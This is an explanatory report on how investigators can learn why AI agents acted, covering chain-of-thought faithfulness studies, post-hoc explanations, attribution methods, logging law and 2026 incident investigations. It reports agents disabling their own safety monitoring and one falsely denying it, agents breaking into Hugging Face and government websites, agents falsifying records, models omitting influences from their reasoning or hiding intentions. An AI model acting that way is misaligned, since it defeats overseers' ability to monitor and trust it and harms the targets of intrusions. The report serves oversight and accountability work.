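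Those models had no special training in reasoning, so people hoped that newer models with such training would do better. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two of the newer models by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that failed to acknowledge these hints was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged them.

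### How often newer models mention a hint

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. If the answer changed to that option, a judge model checked whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Hint | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
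|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found it there | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Individual models scored from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to their size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and to a different standard for what counts as an acknowledgement.

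A faithfulness percentage means little without the rule used to calculate it, because different rules can give very different results. Young also tried a procedure that first searched the reasoning for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to judges. On the same texts, this procedure counted 97.3% of the professor hints as acknowledged, while the judge model counted 53.9%. A text that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds passes the phrase search, but a judge may decide that it hides how much the professor mattered.

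The lowest figure in the table may also be partly due to chance, because Young ran each question only once per condition. If 10% of answers changed between runs anyway, and a third of those changes happened to land on the hinted option, the 5,976 runs with one type of hint would include about 200 answers that the hint only appeared to change. For those answers, reasoning that left out the hint would be faithful. This could greatly affect the figure for the 650 answers in the first row, but would matter much less for the 3,232 in the last.

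Models mention hints far less often in the answer the user sees than in their reasoning. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A shop that logs its agent's messages to customers but not the agent's reasoning would therefore lose most of these acknowledgements.

### Influences that arrive through a tool

The hints in these experiments came with the question, whereas the shop's agent got the outdated policy from a search tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and asked for advice on a related question. The same text appeared in either the user's message or a tool's response.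 It either stated the preference directly or was raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

Gema and colleagues then took the answers that followed the preference and checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference.

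A low rate of recorded decisions does little harm if the model seldom follows the preference in the first place. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculate

$$\text{unrecorded influence} = \text{share that follow} \times (1 - \text{share recorded})$$

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, the unrecorded influence is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 20\%$ of all answers. Tool responses were also worse by this measure on every model, by 3 to 21 points.

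Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information is not a dependable way to close the gap. It narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning had become less open about the user's messages.

These results apply only indirectly to the refund. A model may have learned not to mention tailoring its views to a user, but there is no obvious reason for it to omit a refund policy. Still, an investigator shouldn't assume that the reasoning includes everything in a tool's response that affected the decision.

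Omissions also occur without planted hints. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a model that had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts, so the show's position had mattered more than its popularity.

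A longer justification isn't necessarily more informative. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that had to work faithfully from a source they might object to. In 65.1% of cases, an older Claude model argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it. A reader who saw only Claude's reasoning might think the model was acting responsibly and not realize that it had replaced the assigned task with another.

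### Asking the agent why it acted

When someone asks an agent to explain an earlier action, the model receives the old conversation with the new question at the end and writes an answer. Processing the old text again recreates much of the original computation, so the model may contain information about the real cause. But it can answer without using that information, for example by imitating the many human explanations of similar actions in its training data.

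In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one and then add the tens. That method also gives 95, but the model hadn't used it.

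Karvonen and colleagues measured how often later explanations identify a known influence. They used posts about personal conflicts, to which the user had added an opinion about who was at fault, and exam questions with a planted cue. They ran the models with and without the cue. For each type, they found 150 cases in which the cue had changed the answer and 150 in which the model would have given the same answer without it. They then asked the models to explain their answers. The table shows how often the models attributed their answers to the cue.

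| Who explains | User's opinion: changed the answer | User's opinion: no change | Exam cue: changed the answer | Exam cue: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained to explain itself | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading the larger Qwen model's conversation | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

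Without extra training, the models almost never cited the user's opinion as a reason for their answers, even when it had changed them. After training, the small model mentioned the opinion much more often, but just as often when it had made no difference as when it had changed the answer, so its explanations sound more candid but are no more informative. The larger model learned to distinguish the two cases to some extent.

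The last row raises the question of whether a model has information about its own decisions that an outsider couldn't work out. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. They trained each model on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. A model with private access to its own workings should predict its own behaviour better than the other model can, but neither did. On this evidence, a shop might learn just as much about why the agent paid by giving the conversation to a different model and asking that one.

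Other work suggests that models have some limited access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, which is too unreliable for an investigator to depend on. Noticing an artificial pattern is also a different task from explaining a refund decision.

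### A false denial at OpenAI

An agent's later account can also be wrong about what it did. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely told the user it had left the monitoring in place.

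Anyone with a record of the changes could disprove that denial. Establishing why the agents acted as they did is much harder. According to ABC News, both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so OpenAI could apparently read some of their reasoning, but it said it had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

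Both accounts predict what the agents did in these two cases, but they make different predictions for other situations, such as when the agent has no instruction that it could mistake for permission. OpenAI says it is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. This is sensible, because testing agents in new situations can distinguish between the two accounts, while asking the agents further questions probably can't.

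### Scoring the parts of the input

One method that doesn't rely on the model's own words is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. For the refund, a program might highlight the number 60 on the policy page and the customer's last message. Different attribution methods can give very different scores for the same decision, even though each result looks objective.

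Suppose either the old policy or the customer's insistence is almost enough to make the agent pay:

| | Page with the 60-day limit | Page without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Insistent customer | 100% | 90% |
| Calm customer | 90% | 10% |

In the actual run, the page gave the limit and the customer insisted. One method removes each influence separately from the actual input. Each removal lowers the probability of payment from 100% to 90%, so each influence scores 0.1 and neither looks important. Another method starts with neither influence and adds each one separately. Each addition raises the probability from 10% to 90%, so each influence scores 0.8. Shapley values average these two effects and give each influence 0.45.

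All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A report that lists only "an influence of 0.1" for the page would mislead the shop.

Methods based on gradients ask how much the output would change after a tiny change to the input. Suppose the model chooses between paying and refusing, and pays with probability $p$. The probability responds to a small change in the difference between the two scores at the rate

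$$p(1-p)$$

When a model makes a yes-or-no decision with a sigmoid output, an input's gradient score is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". This factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.001 when it is 99.9% certain, so an input that settled the decision can receive a score near zero. Some gradient methods avoid this by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral starting input, but someone has to choose that input.

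The same choice affects methods that remove text. An investigator could delete the policy page, blank out the number or replace 60 with 30. Only the replacement shows whether the agent would have paid under the shop's current limit. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022) found that widely used explanation methods often disagree and that practitioners tend to resolve the disagreements using rules of thumb. It would be better to choose the comparison first, then a method that makes it.

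Removing text requires only the exact context and permission to run the model many times. Computing gradients also requires the model's weights, which a company renting a commercial model doesn't have.

### Reading the numbers inside the model

Researchers who have the weights can also study a model's activations. Probes test whether the activations contain certain information, which can help to locate faulty steps. Suppose a probe can classify a policy page as current or out of date from the activations at step 3. This would show that the model had represented the page's age in some form, but not that the age affected the payment, because a model can hold information that it never uses.

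Attribution graphs are meant to show how information leads to an output. Researchers replace parts of the model with many components that each respond to a recognizable idea. For one output token, they calculate which components activated which others. A graph for the refund might run from "60 days" and "45 days" through "within the limit" to the token that starts the refund call. The researchers can then suppress a component in the original model and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study how a model adds 36 and 59.

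The substitute model doesn't match the original exactly, so Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies, although testing the original model partly answers it. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to certain earlier tokens, which could be the most important part of explaining a refund decision. Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

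Long agent runs make these problems worse. Each graph explains one token, and a run of 50 steps with 500 tokens each has 25,000 tokens, so a researcher has to guess in advance which ones mattered. The graphs also leave out what happened in the search tool or the payment system.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) narrow the search by starting from a specific change to the prompt. They keep the model's response fixed and compare its token probabilities with and without a suggestion in the prompt. Then they train a small module to edit the activations until the model behaves as if the suggestion had been present or absent. The edits show where in the model the suggestion took effect. Much of its influence passed through the text of the question and through filler words, which a human reader would probably have skipped.

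Tools that turn activations into readable descriptions haven't yet proved useful for explaining ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Claude received the conversation, either alone or with one of three such tools. None of the tools improved its predictions, even with different settings or after a night of automated attempts to use them better. The tools often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

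The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a strange habit. Such a habit stands out in the activations, but the cause of an ordinary mistake usually doesn't, because it is a normal part of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations, so their result isn't evidence against methods that change them.

### What an investigator can do with each explanation

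All of these explanations can suggest hypotheses, but hypotheses are usually easy to produce without them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an activation-reading tool had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for likely causes. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Even without a special tool, an engineer at the shop could probably list the outdated page, the insistent customer and a general habit of approving refunds as possible causes.

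Stated reasoning can also corroborate other evidence. If it cites a 60-day limit and the log shows that the model received a page with that limit, the two records support each other. This support is stronger when the task was too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, or when editing the reasoning changes the action. An explanation given later adds much less, because the model can read its earlier reasoning in the conversation and may just be repeating it. Attribution scores count as corroboration if methods that make the same comparison agree.

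To prove a cause, the investigator has to change something and measure the result. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that explained a short piece of code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It got the range of possible results wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the two inputs `a` and `b` reduced this to 1 in 30, which showed that the misleading names had caused most of the errors. Showing the function without the surrounding code made no real difference, and adding a comment to explain what the inputs did only lowered the error rate to about 73%. An AI agent ran this investigation. Similar investigations cost about one or two dollars in model fees, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

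An experiment like this shows which part of the input mattered, but not how the model processed it or which training data produced the behavior. For the refund, the shop could add runs with a calmer customer to its controlled replay of the two policy pages. If the 30-day page stops the payment and the calmer customer doesn't, the stated reasoning was right about the policy. The shop can run this test even if its provider withholds the reasoning text, as long as the shop has saved the context and can still use the same model.

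## Whether investigators get the records they need

A controlled replay of the refund requires the exact context and the original model, and the shop may have neither. Some records of an agent's run were never created because nobody turned on logging. Others were deleted, or are held by a company that won't share them.

### Who holds the records and why they stay closed

Four organizations may each hold part of the record of one refund:

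| Holder | What it has | Why an investigator may not get it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | The context, tool calls and customer's messages | It logged only timings, or deleted the text to protect privacy |
| The model provider | The full reasoning text and the serving configuration | It treats them as trade secrets, or keeps them only briefly |
| The search company | The index version and the pages it returned | It overwrote the old index |
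| The payment company | The transfer and the credentials behind it | It answers only to the account holder or a court |

If each of the four organizations independently has a 90% chance of keeping its log and handing it over, the chance of getting all four is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. The investigator still has to match the logs, which is difficult if they don't share an identifier.

The cost of storage is a weak reason for not keeping text records, though companies often cite it. A 50-step run with 100,000 new tokens takes up about 400 kilobytes. A million such runs would fill 400 gigabytes, which costs roughly $10 a month at a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte. Agents that work from screenshots need far more space. At 50 half-megabyte images per run, storing a million runs would cost more than $500 a month. Copies of a whole working environment are larger still. Services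 that index every entry for searching charge much more, but the shop could keep the text in cheap storage and index only the identifiers.

Privacy is a better reason to keep fewer records. A customer who wants a refund may mention an illness, a divorce or a home address, and a full log keeps all of it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Keeping fewer logs also reduces what can leak. But these limits make failures harder to diagnose, as Anthropic found in 2025 when its own privacy controls kept engineers from examining the conversations that had gone wrong.

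Short retention has the same justification, but many failures are discovered late. Suppose a provider deletes its records after 30 days and the shop's accountant checks refunds at the end of each 90-day quarter. By then, the provider will have deleted its records for two-thirds of the refunds. The shop could reduce the conflict by storing personal details separately, keeping payment records longer than ordinary chat records, and suspending deletion as soon as somebody complains. The GDPR allows a company to refuse a deletion request if it needs the data for a legal claim.

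Model providers have commercial and safety grounds for withholding a model's reasoning. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the raw text from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Competitors can train their own models on such text. The safety argument is that a provider that shows the raw text to every customer has a reason to train the model to write more presentable reasoning, which would then be less useful to investigators. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which models penalized for revealing bad intentions learned to hide them.

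This is a fair argument against publishing all reasoning, but not against giving it to an investigator who has promised confidentiality. The shop also needs the saved context more than it needs the reasoning text.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Both reasons can apply to the same record. But the company deciding what is too sensitive to release is often the one whose conduct is in question.

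### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires systems that it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and oversee its operation. The provider, which is the company that develops the system and offers it or puts it into use under its own name, must keep the logs for at least six months (Article 19). The deployer, which is the organization that uses the system, has the same duty (Article 26). Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period.

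None of these logging duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Refunds aren't on the list, so these articles wouldn't require the shop to log anything about the agent's decision. But if the shop also let an agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, that would probably count as assessing creditworthiness, which is on the list.

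Even then, the law might not secure the records an investigator needs. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For other systems, it describes the purposes of the log. A company could argue that a log of times, tool names and errors meets those purposes, although technical standards may eventually specify more. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, since a customer might learn only a year later that a refusal had damaged her credit record.

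Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's own control, and a shop that rents its model doesn't control the provider's servers. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Authorities can request the provider's logs under Article 21, but a customer has no equivalent right.

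A customer may get an explanation under Article 86, which covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a system on the Annex III list, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

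People probably can't rely on the right in Article 86 before December 2027, because it depends on the high-risk classification, which takes effect for listed uses that month. Lawyers could still disagree about whether the postponement covers Article 86, because it is outside the chapter with the logging duties.

For a refused instalment plan, the shop would have to explain whether the agent decided alone or advised an employee, and which facts affected the decision, but not the model's internal computation. The article also doesn't set out how to check that the explanation is true, so a shop might pass on the model's stated reasoning even if it is wrong.

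### Evidence in court and explanations under data-protection law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The directive makes evidence easier to obtain in two ways.

Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim for compensation plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. Under Article 10, if the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but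 faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules give companies a reason to keep good logs, since a manufacturer without records will find it hard to rebut a presumption. But Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has "at its disposal", so a company that routinely deletes its logs after a month could argue that it has nothing to disclose. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption for technically difficult cases and show that a defect was likely.

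The directive wouldn't help anyone in the refund case. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses, and the shop is a company that lost money. It could have applied if the agent had told a customer that a heater with a damaged cable was safe to use and the heater had caused a fire.

The GDPR already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this right means in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer as not creditworthy enough.

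The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests case by case. National law can't exclude the right to this account in every case involving a trade secret.

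This ruling fits the evidence on explanations better than Article 86 does. A shop can use replay to test a statement about what would have changed the result. Suppose the agent had wrongly refused a valid refund, with no human involved. The shop might tell the customer that the order was 45 days old and that the agent would have paid at 30 days or fewer. If the agent still refused in re-runs with a 30-day-old order, that explanation would be false.

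The right may not cover such a refusal, because it applies only to decisions that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Refusing a customer money they are legally owed arguably has a legal effect, but refusing a voluntary refund on a cheap item may not.

| Rule | When it applies | What the shop would owe for the wrong refund |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | From 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | Nothing, because refunds aren't a listed use |
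| AI Act, Article 86 | In practice, from 2 December 2027 | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Product Liability Directive, Articles 9 and 10 | To products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Nothing, because the loss is purely financial |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Now | Probably nothing, because the customer got the money; possibly an explanation if the agent had refused |

So none of these rules would have required the shop to keep the outdated policy page. Accounting law would require it to keep a record of the payment, but survival of the other records would depend on the shop's own policies and contracts.

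### Six days inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, sent three people to OpenAI's offices to investigate. They had much better access than a shop would have. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they worked and what still limited them.

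They took no payment from OpenAI, but it gave them free use of a model for the analysis. The original plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps they had found while drafting, which brought the total to six days. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the company's handling of the incident. Even with complete transcripts, the investigators would have left some of the most important causes unexamined.

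The investigators received two main sets of records. The first came from the agents' message board and held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Once the investigators had reassembled the fragments, the set came to more than 70,000 messages and files. The second held about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning.

The way a company selects transcripts limits what investigators can learn from them. OpenAI found the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, so that sample can't show how many agents knew of the attack and stayed out of it. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for any contact with the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. Wijk and colleagues say the return visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days,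 it would have relied on the narrower sample.

The records were still incomplete. Transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators worked out approximate ones themselves during their second visit. Most transcripts were also missing small fragments, partly because the agents' working environments had restarted, and some transcripts ended early.

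To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of this size, finding the actions for 91 messages, for example, would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 84% to 95%. They also found that agents had falsified some of the records.

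The investigators also couldn't send requests to the main model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. This ruled out a controlled replay, so the investigators could read the agents' stated reasons but couldn't test them on that model.

### When AI agents read the evidence

Even with these gaps, the investigators had far more text than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and about 65,000 hours for all of them. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have 144 hours in total.

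The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often in large teams with several levels of delegation. They estimate this used about $400,000 of credits, or roughly $300 per transcript including the cost of analysing the messages. Few outside investigators could pay that without the company's help.

The analysis agents made errors and poor judgements that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't always make the most important findings stand out. Spot checks were slow because short extracts made little sense without much of the surrounding text. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the behaviour look more excusable or more impressive than it was.

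Another conflict of interest was that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but they say the investigation would have been completely infeasible without it in the time they had.

This limits the argument for fuller logs. The shop's investigator can go straight to one payment, but someone investigating hundreds of agents over several days first has to find which events matter. The more text there is, the more that person depends on automated readers, whose errors are hard to detect. Better indexing and timestamps for each action would have helped here, and timestamps take up almost no space.

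OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted the models' raw reasoning more than a hundred times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty quotations in the public one, for commercial reasons. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased the rest and said that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, an aviation accident investigator with legal powers doesn't need an airline's invitation, and so has less reason to worry about losing future access.

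### Investigations from public traces

Researchers can avoid that dependence by using records that no AI company controls. Agents that browse the web leave traces in public archives and in the logs of online services. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, uses these traces to reconstruct what agents did. It can publish this evidence for others to check, and no company can redact it. However, outsiders can see only the agents' requests, not the prompts or reasoning behind them.

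Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists five cases from September and October 2026. Two of the entries read "Model and operator unknown", so nobody knows whom to ask for the internal logs.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) is based mainly on the public records of a web security service. It identifies three attempts to break into providers of public data. It links two of these to agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged, because the targets, methods and timing matched. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded, but the public records are incomplete, so the paper can't rule out successful attempts elsewhere.

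On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The two accounts probably overlap. If so, the public traces pointed to the right company but couldn't show how far its agents had got.

A second investigation, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), shows what outsiders can infer about an agent's purpose. Agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website in one day. They were probably trying to answer a question from a public benchmark of web searches, because the data they requested matched it. But the investigators couldn't determine the purpose of one series of unusual requests without seeing the agents' reasoning. They also didn't confidently attribute similar activity on a Canadian government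 site to OpenAI, although the methods resembled those in earlier cases.

Outside researchers can also find incidents that a company hasn't described. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had found signs of agent activity before and after the period covered by their first report. Public traces are therefore good for discovering incidents and checking a company's account, but they rarely show which step went wrong or why. They would be useless for investigating the refund, which left no public trace.

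### Access for embedded evaluators since October 2026

After the summer's incidents, AI companies began to let outside evaluators work in their offices for longer periods. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model shortly before release, whereas incidents such as the one at Hugging Face arise much earlier. It wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

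In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. The Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

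Investigators may have access to evidence that the public can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

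That may be an acceptable trade if readers trust METR's judgement. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts would want to examine it themselves. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, argues that evaluators can't simply verify a company's claims, because the science of these risks is too young to have settled methods for doing so. Experts will find it hard to develop such methods if they can't see one another's evidence.

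OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, with set limits on their access. They may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of their work.

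OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but agrees that the company hasn't kept Altman's promise.

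Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which its staff can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning, and review selected alignment tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce calls this "not comparable" to employee-like access. It will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least see where evidence is missing.

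OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was internal, so the public might learn nothing from an assessment of a similar model. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
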